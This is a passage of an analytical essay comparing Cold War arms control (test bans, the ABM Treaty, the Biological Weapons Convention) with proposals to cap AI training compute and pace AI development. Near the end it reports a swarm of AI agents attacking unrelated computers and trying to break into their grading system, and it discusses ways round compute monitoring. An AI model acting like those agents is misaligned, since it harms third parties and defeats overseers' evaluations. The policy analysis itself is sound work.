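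In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, and the American and British envoys proposed a ban that did not require them. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the three governments signed on 5 August, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but left underground tests legal. Averell Harriman, the American envoy, suspected that Khrushchev mainly wanted to isolate China, which would refuse to join.

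### What the 1963 treaty stopped

The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing larger underground tests the same month. These totals come from the Arms Control Association's yearly figures.

| Country | Tests to the end of 1963 | 1964 to September 1996 | Since then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 347 | 683 | 0 |
| Soviet Union / Russia | 221 | 494 | 0 |
| Britain | 23 | 22 | 0 |
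| France | 9 | 201 | 0 |
| China | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| India | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| North Korea | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| All | 600 | 1,446 | 10 |

The three original parties to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty carried out twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. Underground testing produced the warheads for Poseidon and Minuteman III. The treaty did greatly reduce radioactive fallout, although France and China did not join and kept testing in the air for years.

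The Partial Test Ban Treaty also made very large explosions harder to test, because it moved testing underground. Based on the yields in Atomic Archive's *Total Nuclear Testing Yields*, China's 23 atmospheric tests averaged about 950 kilotons and its 22 underground tests about 70. France's averages were 200 and 25. But designers were already moving towards smaller warheads, several of which could fit on one missile, so the United States and the Soviet Union had less and less need for the large tests they gave up.

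### The 150-kiloton threshold

In 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Whether a test broke the treaty could now depend on an estimate of the explosion's size. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes the treaty as stuck in the Senate during the Reagan administration while officials argued over Soviet cheating.

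Much of that argument was about rock. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield Y, in kilotons, from its magnitude m with a formula of roughly this form:

m = a + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

Seismologists can estimate a test's yield Y, in kilotons, from its seismic magnitude using the formula magnitude = a + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, where the constant a depends on the ground. The old, cold rock under the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, carried seismic waves better than the hotter rock under Nevada, so a was about 0.35 higher at Semipalatinsk. Analysts who used the Nevada value would overestimate Soviet yields by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, and would mistake a legal test of 150 kilotons for an illegal one of about 440.

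In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, using a sensor cable buried close to the bomb. The treaty came into force in 1990. The treaty's cap on test yields did not stop the United States from developing the W88, a submarine warhead with a yield of roughly 450 kilotons, because designers could test it at reduced yield.

### The comprehensive ban

The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. That September the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions of any size, opened for signature. It cannot come into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine have not. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists them as the United States, China, Iran, Egypt, Israel, India, Pakistan,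 North Korea and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023.

Most states nevertheless behave as if the ban applied. India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which had signed the treaty, carried out all ten tests since it opened for signature, the most recent in September 2017. More than 90 percent of the treaty's 337 planned monitoring facilities are operating, according to Kommersant, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty comes into force.

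A government could still try to hide a small test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Under ideal conditions this cuts the seismic signal by a factor of about 70, so a one-kiloton explosion would register like one of 14 tons. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026) said the experiment would improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment to allegations that China secretly tests this way, though China denies testing.

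It is unclear how much a state could learn from an explosion small enough to escape notice. The Arms Control Association, discussing a disputed claim about North Korea in 2010, says a one-ton blast could not have advanced that country's understanding. An experienced nuclear power might learn more from one, because it could compare the result with its earlier tests.

In October 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department already tests them in many ways that don't involve a nuclear explosion, and that later official statements did not clarify what he meant. Russia's envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said Moscow would take proportionate countermeasures if the United States or anyone else tested (Digi24, *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele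 nucleare*). Both countries' testing moratoria were still holding in September 2026.

### Accuracy and simulation

None of these treaties limited missile flight tests, so missiles kept becoming more accurate. The distance at which a warhead can destroy a silo grows only with the cube root of its yield, so halving the typical miss distance raises the chance of destroying the silo as much as multiplying the yield by eight.

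The typical miss of American submarine missiles fell from roughly 900 metres for the Polaris A-3, which entered service in 1964, to roughly 100 metres for the Trident II, which entered service in 1990. Against a silo, a ninefold gain in accuracy is equivalent to multiplying the yield by about 700. Any improvement in the explosive that a test ban might have prevented would have been far smaller.

Computers took over some of the work of nuclear tests. Weapons laboratories simulate how a warhead implodes and burns, then check the results against records of past tests and against experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. In 1997 the fastest American weapons computer could do about one trillion operations a second. El Capitan, which the Livermore laboratory began using in 2024, could do about 1.7 million trillion, an average increase of roughly 70 percent a year.

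The United States has not deployed a warhead with a newly designed nuclear explosive since it stopped testing. It has refurbished old warheads and improved the parts around the explosive, such as the W76's fuze. Simulation seems to have been good enough to maintain tested designs, but not to make officials trust an untested one.

It also works best for the country with the most data. The United States can check its codes against 1,030 tests, while China has 45. Experts quoted by Losey (2025) warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up.

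### The ABM Treaty's limits on development

The United States and the Soviet Union went further with missile defences. Their treaty of May 1972, reproduced in FAS's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty also set strict qualitative limits, meant to reduce what the official commentary calls the pressures of technological change.

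Article V bars both countries from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The same ban covers launchers that fire more than one interceptor at a time and systems for reloading launchers quickly. In FAS's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the two countries extended the ban to interceptors carrying more than one independently guided warhead. They set no limit that day on such warheads for the missiles the interceptors were meant to stop.

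These rules made breakout harder. A country with one fixed site would need years to build a nationwide defence, and satellites would see the construction. A country that had already perfected mobile launchers could produce them in factories and deploy them much faster.

The ABM Treaty's negotiators had to decide when work on a forbidden system became a violation. Gerard Smith told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development began when a prototype left the laboratory for field testing, the point at which the other side could start to observe it. The American delegation had also listed signs that a missile had been "tested in an ABM mode", such as flights against a target that moved like a long-range missile or to heights where no aircraft fly.

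### Lasers and Agreed Statement D

In 1972 missile defences consisted of interceptors, launchers and radars. The negotiators of the ABM Treaty knew that other technologies might replace these, so in Agreed Statement D they addressed systems "based on other physical principles". If anyone created such a system, the parties would discuss specific limits on it and could agree to amend the treaty.

President Reagan made this a practical question in March 1983, when he announced a research programme on missile defence, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative. Its scientists were studying lasers and particle beams, including some that would be based in space. In October 1985 his administration declared that the treaty allowed it to develop and test such weapons.

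The argument was about how Article II's definition of an ABM system affected the treaty's later articles. Article II defines such a system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars.

Officials who favoured the new, broad reading said that this list was the definition, so Article V covered only those three components. Statement D dealt separately with lasers and provided for discussing limits on them once they existed. The officials argued that there would be no reason to discuss limits later if the treaty already banned the work.

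Defenders of the traditional reading said the word "currently" showed that the list only gave examples. They held that Article V banned the development of any space-based defence, including a laser, and that Statement D covered lasers at a fixed site on land, which a country could develop and test on an agreed range but could not deploy without an amendment.

The traditional reading fits the text better. The stated purpose of Statement D is to ensure that neither party deploys ABM systems except as Article III permits, which makes sense only if Article III already covers lasers. Articles III and V use the same definition, so Article V must cover them too. The broad reading would also have banned testing an ordinary interceptor on a satellite while allowing tests of a laser there.

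The administration said it would keep to the traditional reading in practice for the time being. In March 1987 several former defense secretaries publicly supported that reading, and Senator Sam Nunn reached the same conclusion after studying the negotiating record. Congress then withheld money for tests that went beyond it. The treaty held only because American politicians enforced it, since the Soviet Union could have complained about a forbidden test in space but could not have stopped it.

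### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Article VI of the ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. A large radar in the interior could track warheads in their last minutes and direct interceptors at them, and it takes much longer to build than the interceptors.

In 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building such a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it would track objects in space, which another agreed statement permitted. Photographs could establish the radar's location and the direction it faced, but not its purpose. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it broke the treaty, and the government dismantled it before it ever operated. In *No Losers*, Perkovich counts this as a violation that the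 Soviet Union corrected.

### The American withdrawal

Doty called the ABM Treaty the model of arms control that met all three aims, making war less likely, less destructive and cheaper to prepare for. His case is good on cost, since the United States and the Soviet Union both gave up plans for large defences. It is weaker on destructiveness, because warheads multiplied while the treaty was in force.

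President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001, and the United States left on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. His administration wanted a missile defence against countries such as North Korea and Iran and, according to Dawn's *The ABM Treaty*, found Article V restrictive. Perkovich notes that Russia was complying with the treaty.

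Two days after the treaty ended, work began on interceptor silos in Alaska. In 2020 an American destroyer shot down a target that imitated an ICBM, in a test that Article V would have forbidden. By then the United States had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than half the number the treaty had allowed. The administration had needed relief from the rules on what it could test and where it could build more than from the limit on numbers.

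### The Biological Weapons Convention

In April 1972, a month before the ABM Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because it covers the substances themselves, it avoids the loophole that the Hague declaration of 1899 had left for gas released from canisters. The convention has no inspections, and a state that suspects a breach can only consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council.

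Western governments accepted this partly because they thought biological weapons were of little use. Germs act slowly and depend on the weather, and a nuclear power already had a more reliable way to threaten cities. Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969 without waiting for a treaty.

Soon after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet leaders created a network of laboratories and factories, later known as Biopreparat, under cover of civilian medical research. Its tens of thousands of employees worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox and bred strains that resisted antibiotics.

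Work on biological weapons is hard for outsiders to detect, because the same fermenting tanks can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory developing drug-resistant plague looks like one trying to cure it. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it. Thirteen years later, in 1992, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed families, mapped where the victims had been, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

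Outsiders learned of the programme from people inside it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the convention.

Scharre and Lamberth count the ban on biological weapons among the most successful arms control agreements, though they acknowledge violations. That is fair if success means that armies have not used such weapons. But the convention bans developing and producing them, and it did not stop the Soviet Union, one of its three main sponsors, from doing both.

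### Visibility or military value

| Rule | Activity banned | What outsiders could see | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1963 test ban | Explosions in air, space and water | Flashes and fallout | One suspected breach |
| 1974 threshold | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | Approximate size | Years of accusations, no proven breach |
| 1996 ban | All nuclear explosions | All but very small ones | Ten tests, none by signatories |
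| ABM Treaty, Article V | Development of mobile and space-based defences | Field tests, not laboratory work | Held until the United States left |
| ABM Treaty, Article VI | Early-warning radars facing inland | Construction | One breach, detected and reversed |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Development and production of germ weapons | Almost nothing | Large secret programme |

The suspected breach in the first row is a double flash that an American satellite detected over the southern oceans in 1979. The Arms Control Association thinks it was probably an Israeli test with South African help. Both countries were parties to the 1963 treaty, and no government has officially confirmed what happened.

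Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on whether states want to limit a weapon. Visibility better explains which of these limits states secretly broke. Nuclear tests were worth far more to a superpower than biological weapons were, yet the superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere, while the Soviet Union kept making anthrax in secret.

The military value of what a treaty bans better explains who refused to sign and who left. India, Pakistan and North Korea wanted tested weapons and stayed out of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The United States wanted a missile defence and openly withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

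The bans on visible activities may also have lasted because the parties gave up little by obeying them. In 1963 they could move their tests underground, and by 1996 the five oldest nuclear powers had the results of 2,045 explosions. Article V fits this explanation less well, because nothing else could have replaced a defence in space. It lasted thirty years, but neither country had a working system of that kind to give up.

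## Capping computing power for AI when algorithms improve

Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialized chips. The number of arithmetic operations the chips perform is the model's *training compute*, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For arms control, a large training run resembles a nuclear test in that developers of the most capable models have not found a way to skip it, and the building where it happens is hard to hide.

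### Why count operations

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer to limit what AI models can do. They propose limiting computing operations instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues explain in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* why the number of operations used to train a model is a good basis for a threshold. Models trained with more operations generally perform better. Developers can estimate the number before training, and regulators can check it afterwards. The largest training runs cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies.

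Pistillo and colleagues want regulators to use a threshold as a filter that picks out models for closer study, and governments have mostly used it that way. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if they trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations. The threshold's accuracy matters much more for a ban, because a ban would stop work on a harmless model that crossed it, while a filter would only require the developer to write some reports.

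Few companies make the hardware for AI. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms make most of the special memory that AI chips need. China is developing its own supply chain, so this concentration may not last.

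A treaty has to define its unit of computing power, as the naval treaties had to define the ton. Chips can calculate with numbers 32, 16 or 8 bits long, and they work faster with shorter ones. If a treaty counted an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, developers could do twice as many operations under the same cap by switching to the shorter format. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

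### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They fear that *superintelligence*, AI much better than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods. In their paper, they draft a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. They call its numbers guesses and accept that the political will for it does not exist yet.

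| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report in advance; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve; only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The cap is below the computing power that developers have already used to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by the middle of 2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. The Washington treaty also set limits below existing fleets, but it made navies scrap the excess, whereas the draft would let people keep using existing models. Its stricter limit on further training is meant to stop developers from improving those models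 much.

The limits on hardware follow from the limits on training. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. At a realistic speed, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, the threshold for monitoring, and two years to perform 10^24, the threshold for the ban.

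Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. The United States and China could also agree to limit yearly production, so that no country could stockpile chips for a quick breakout. Members could not sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members without special permission.

Inspectors would also need to tell what a chip is doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than *inference*, the running of a finished model. Slow cables could therefore prevent a data centre from training a new model while still letting it answer users' questions. If inspectors could not tell training from inference, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

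The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Members could respond to violations, including those by countries that never joined, with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attacks on AI hardware.

### What a fixed cap would buy

*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in training methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. In the model K = N × q, the cap limits N, the number of operations, but better algorithms raise q, what a developer gets from each operation.

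Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the standard figure of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024). They used data from 2012 to 2023 and focused on *pre-training*, the stage in which a model first learns general patterns from a large dataset.

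The higher figures come from MIRI's own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025. It fitted a line through the models that reached a given level of capability with less training compute than any before them. The slope implied that the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year, including gains from *post-training*, the further training done after the initial run. This probably overstates progress, because newer models are more likely to have been trained on the test questions, and many of them score better partly by computing for longer before they answer.

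Most other estimates are close to the bottom of the range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three, which imply that the compute needed halves every six to eight months, or falls by a factor of about 3 to 4 a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a factor of only about 1.6 a year if the data and the size of the model stay the same.

The table applies the published range to a cap of 10^24. The middle columns show how many operations a developer would have needed to match a run at the cap using the methods available when the cap began. The last two show the cap the parties would need to keep capability constant.

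| Yearly fall in compute needed | Worth of a 10^24 run after one year | After three years | Constant-capability cap after one year | After three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 3 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 16 times | 1.6 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^27 | 6.3 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^20 |
| 60 times | 6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^18 |

After one year at the slowest of these rates, a training run at the cap would be as effective as the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3. To prevent this, the parties would have to lower the cap by about 9 percent a month, or by 29 percent a month at the fastest rate. It seems unlikely that compute needs could fall 60-fold three years in a row, so the bottom right of the table is best read as a sign of how little anyone knows about where the cap would need to be. A model trained with 27 times the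 effective compute also does not become 27 times as capable, since each increase in compute brings a smaller improvement than the last.

The limit on unmonitored chips weakens too. If compute needs fall threefold each year, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today will take 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s could then train it in a week without anyone having to report it. If compute needs fall 60-fold each year, this would happen in about 13 months. To keep such a model two years out of reach of an undeclared cluster, the parties would have to cut the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and, even at the slowest rate, to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, but they doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

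Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to almost two years of progress at the slowest rate. A cap that fell on a schedule could be far too high within a month of such a discovery.

The draft agreement lets the head of its technical agency change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Either country could therefore block a lasting reduction. The one with better algorithms would have more reason to do so, because an unchanged cap would benefit it more than its rival. The EU's process is simpler because the European Commission can amend the threshold without a rival government's agreement.

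### Computing power for research

The draft includes research bans on the expectation that a cap on training would not stop algorithms from improving. But researchers need computing power to test ideas, so a low enough cap might slow their work too. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to measure how low it would have to be.

He listed 36 innovations used to pre-train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had described their methods in detail. For each one, he added up the operations used in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware. Some papers did not give enough information to determine both figures.

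The transformer took only about 4 × 10^19 operations to develop, on a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A single training run at the draft's cap uses 25,000 times as many. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can prove that they work without training a whole model. Some of the nine did need a lot of hardware for a short time. Researchers developed one, a way of splitting a model's memory between chips, on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

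Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps. About half would have been possible if each project had been limited to the roughly 2 × 10^21 operations used to train GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. The result was the same when he limited each project to the speed of eight H100s. The draft agreement is looser on both counts, letting researchers use up to 16 H100s and 10^22 operations per run without telling anyone.

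He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His method understates the computing behind each innovation, perhaps by a lot, because it leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. But researchers working under a cap would waste less and run their machines for longer, which would weaken the cap's effect. The operations used per innovation rose by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median in 2028, leaving out the innovations that need almost no operations, will be 10^24 operations on about 1,000 H100s, and a cap would then interfere with research much more. But the trend may only show that researchers use whatever hardware they have.

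Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues report findings more encouraging for a cap in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from the estimate that algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Important innovations from the period, tested in small training runs, accounted for a gain of less than 10 times. Other innovations described in the literature added another factor of less than 10, so the total in small runs was under 100 times, or about 1.5 times a year. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* explains that most of the remaining gain came from innovations that save more as training runs get larger.

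Both findings can be true. Researchers may be able to invent a better method with little computing power but need an enormous training run to get most of its benefit. In that case a cap would not stop discoveries, but it would reduce their benefit, and it would lose its effect more slowly than the table suggests. How much more slowly depends on whether a training run of 10^24 operations counts as small. That is far more computing than the experiments behind most of the innovations on Barnett's list used, so developers working just under the cap might still get much of the benefit.

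### Ways around the cap

Developers could also perform the same number of operations but change where or when they perform them. Barnett's *Closing Window* describes several ways to do this.

A developer could split a training run among many small clusters, which is called *distributed training*. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each cluster work alone for many steps before sharing its results, so an internet connection can be enough. Barnett cites a group that trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet and published it in 2026.

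A hundred clusters of 16 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about a week if the slow connections between them caused no delay. They would cost about $50 million. The draft agreement forbids linking them, but an inspector who visited any one cluster would find a legal number of chips. The draft also limits the memory of an unmonitored cluster, which restricts the size of the model it can hold. Barnett suggests that governments could lower the limits further or rely on intelligence agencies to find linked clusters. Another of Barnett's suggestions is to ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but a competent state might disguise it.

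The developer could also use less compute in training and more afterwards. Reasoning models, for example, give better answers by working on a question for longer. A cap on training does not count the compute used to answer questions, known as inference. Pistillo and colleagues report that improvements made after training can improve a model as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. They suggest setting thresholds lower to leave a margin. If a model needs a great deal of inference to become dangerous, only large, monitored data centres could supply it, but inspectors would need to know what the model was working on, not just that it was running.

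Finally, a developer could keep or steal a model that already exists. Under the Washington treaty a navy could prove it had given up a battleship by sinking it, but a developer has no comparable way to prove it has given up a model. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which someone could copy in about five minutes over a connection at the draft's limit of 25 gigabits a second. Training also leaves copies on many chips and saved versions along the way. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

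Training a leading model can take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model. Barnett therefore wants governments to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, because once one exists, governments would have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

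### Is there an equivalent of tonnage?

The R Street Institute objects that "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain". It argues that the number of parameters, or weights, in a model is a poor measure of its capability, and that outsiders cannot tell a compliant research programme from one that breaks the rules.

The objection about parameters is correct but doesn't apply to the proposals, which count operations. Like tons, operations are a rough measure of strength, and designers can get more out of each one. But a ship can be measured years after its launch, whereas a finished model carries no record of the operations that produced it, so inspectors need the developer's logs or must have monitored the chips during training. Battleships also improved slowly enough for navies to wait years between conferences, while even at Gundlach's rate of 1.6 times a year, each operation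 would become more than a hundred times as effective in ten years.

Those who favour a cap have several replies, and each depends on inspectors seeing something different.

| Reply | What inspectors must be able to observe | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower the thresholds | Ever smaller training runs, and how capable new models are for their size | Small clusters are hard to find |
| Track the chips | Factory output, sales and the location of each cluster | Smuggling and military sites |
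| Monitor how owners use chips | Whether a chip is training a model or running one | Methods untested against a determined state |
| Restrict research | What several thousand specialists are working on | Small or secret teams, and research done by AI |

Lower thresholds make sense only if governments know how fast algorithms are improving. The draft's monitored band would help, because inspectors could test models trained within it and see what 10^23 operations can now produce. Finding the smaller clusters is harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Each cut in the threshold would also cover more of the universities and small companies that a high threshold was meant to spare.

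Hardware monitoring has the best prospects for now because so few factories make AI chips. Chips that can securely report their own use would make monitoring much easier, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need to be on site, where they might learn much more than the number of operations the chips perform.

The draft requires developers to submit all their training code and give inspectors supervised access to their data. Its agency would pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments, so an American company's most valuable methods would reach China. Under Article IV of the version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, the agency keeps what it learns about a declared run to itself unless it finds a violation, and a developer may go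 ahead if it hears nothing for 30 days. That version protects secrets better, but each government has to trust the agency's judgment about the other's training runs.

Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in earlier arms control, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) argues that AI makes it worse. Chips could use cryptography to prove what they did without revealing the details, but better analysis with AI would also let a rival infer more from the same records.

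Restricting research is the most direct way to stop better algorithms from eroding limits on computing power, but it is also the hardest to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them, track where they work and protect those who report violations. They might notice if top researchers suddenly disappeared into a secret programme, but they would not notice a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers.

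Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can withdraw a method that has been widely read. Governments could, though, repair a monitoring system that someone had learned to fool. A research ban therefore has to start early, when the case for it is least obvious.

A cap on computing power would also work much less well if AI systems did the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether AI systems that improve their own software could make progress faster and faster without new hardware. If they could, a cap on chips would hardly matter. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much, so their draft agreement let people keep running them. AI companies have since been racing to automate research, and inspectors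 would have to monitor inference as closely as training for models that can do it.

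## Limiting the pace of AI development

A cap on training compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. A limit on pace would slow the improvement directly by holding down g, its yearly growth factor. The 2026 proposals focus on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, because it could raise g. If each model speeds up the research behind the next one, the time between models shrinks.

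The best-known proposal comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), an essay dated 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had that summer attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked machines.

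He thought the 2023 calls for a slowdown made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

### Evaluators, companies and China

As a first step, Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, including during training, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, and OpenAI followed.

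The second step was for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products, so the companies would need government permission for some of this. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards while they waited for legislation.

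The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, describes a ladder of four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which, according to the column, Amodei modeled on SALT. Falcucci's letter to a newspaper, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, also notes that Amodei mentioned SALT.

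TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei called agreement on a global pause unlikely. In remarks quoted by a hostile blog post, *Silly* (2026), he said he hoped the American and Chinese presidents would agree to ban AI's use for biological weapons, but thought a joint limit on the pace of development would be "very difficult" because of the military incentives.

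### The waiting period

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) put the speed limit in a form that a legislature could enact. It listed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit and pacing in general.

It was hard to decide where the speed limit should start, since AI companies have used their models for years to write code that filters data and for other routine jobs. At the far extreme, a model would build its successor with no human understanding of the process. Under Amodei's proposal, a company that finished a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

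Anthropic adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. It also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report, says that the company used the time to move staff into security work and fix more than 18,000 flaws in its internal systems.

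If a treaty ever adopted such a rule, it would measure time in days, which better algorithms do not shorten. The London naval treaty of 1936 similarly required four months' notice, but it also required giving rivals a new ship's main characteristics. Anthropic's 14-day period does not require it to tell its competitors anything.

### How a delay slows the loop

Researchers do not stop work during the wait. They go on with the previous model, so they lose only the difference between the two. Let W be the length of the wait and s the factor by which the new model speeds up research compared with the old one. In W days the old model does what the new one would have done in W/s days, so the delay to the next generation is

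W × (1 − 1/s)

A 60-day wait sets a company back 30 days if the new model doubles the speed of research, but about five days if the model speeds research up by 10 percent. The rule therefore slows a company more as AI contributes more to AI research.

The delays then add up. As a hypothetical example, suppose building the first new model takes 120 days, every later one needs the same amount of research, and each model doubles the speed of research once its wait is over.

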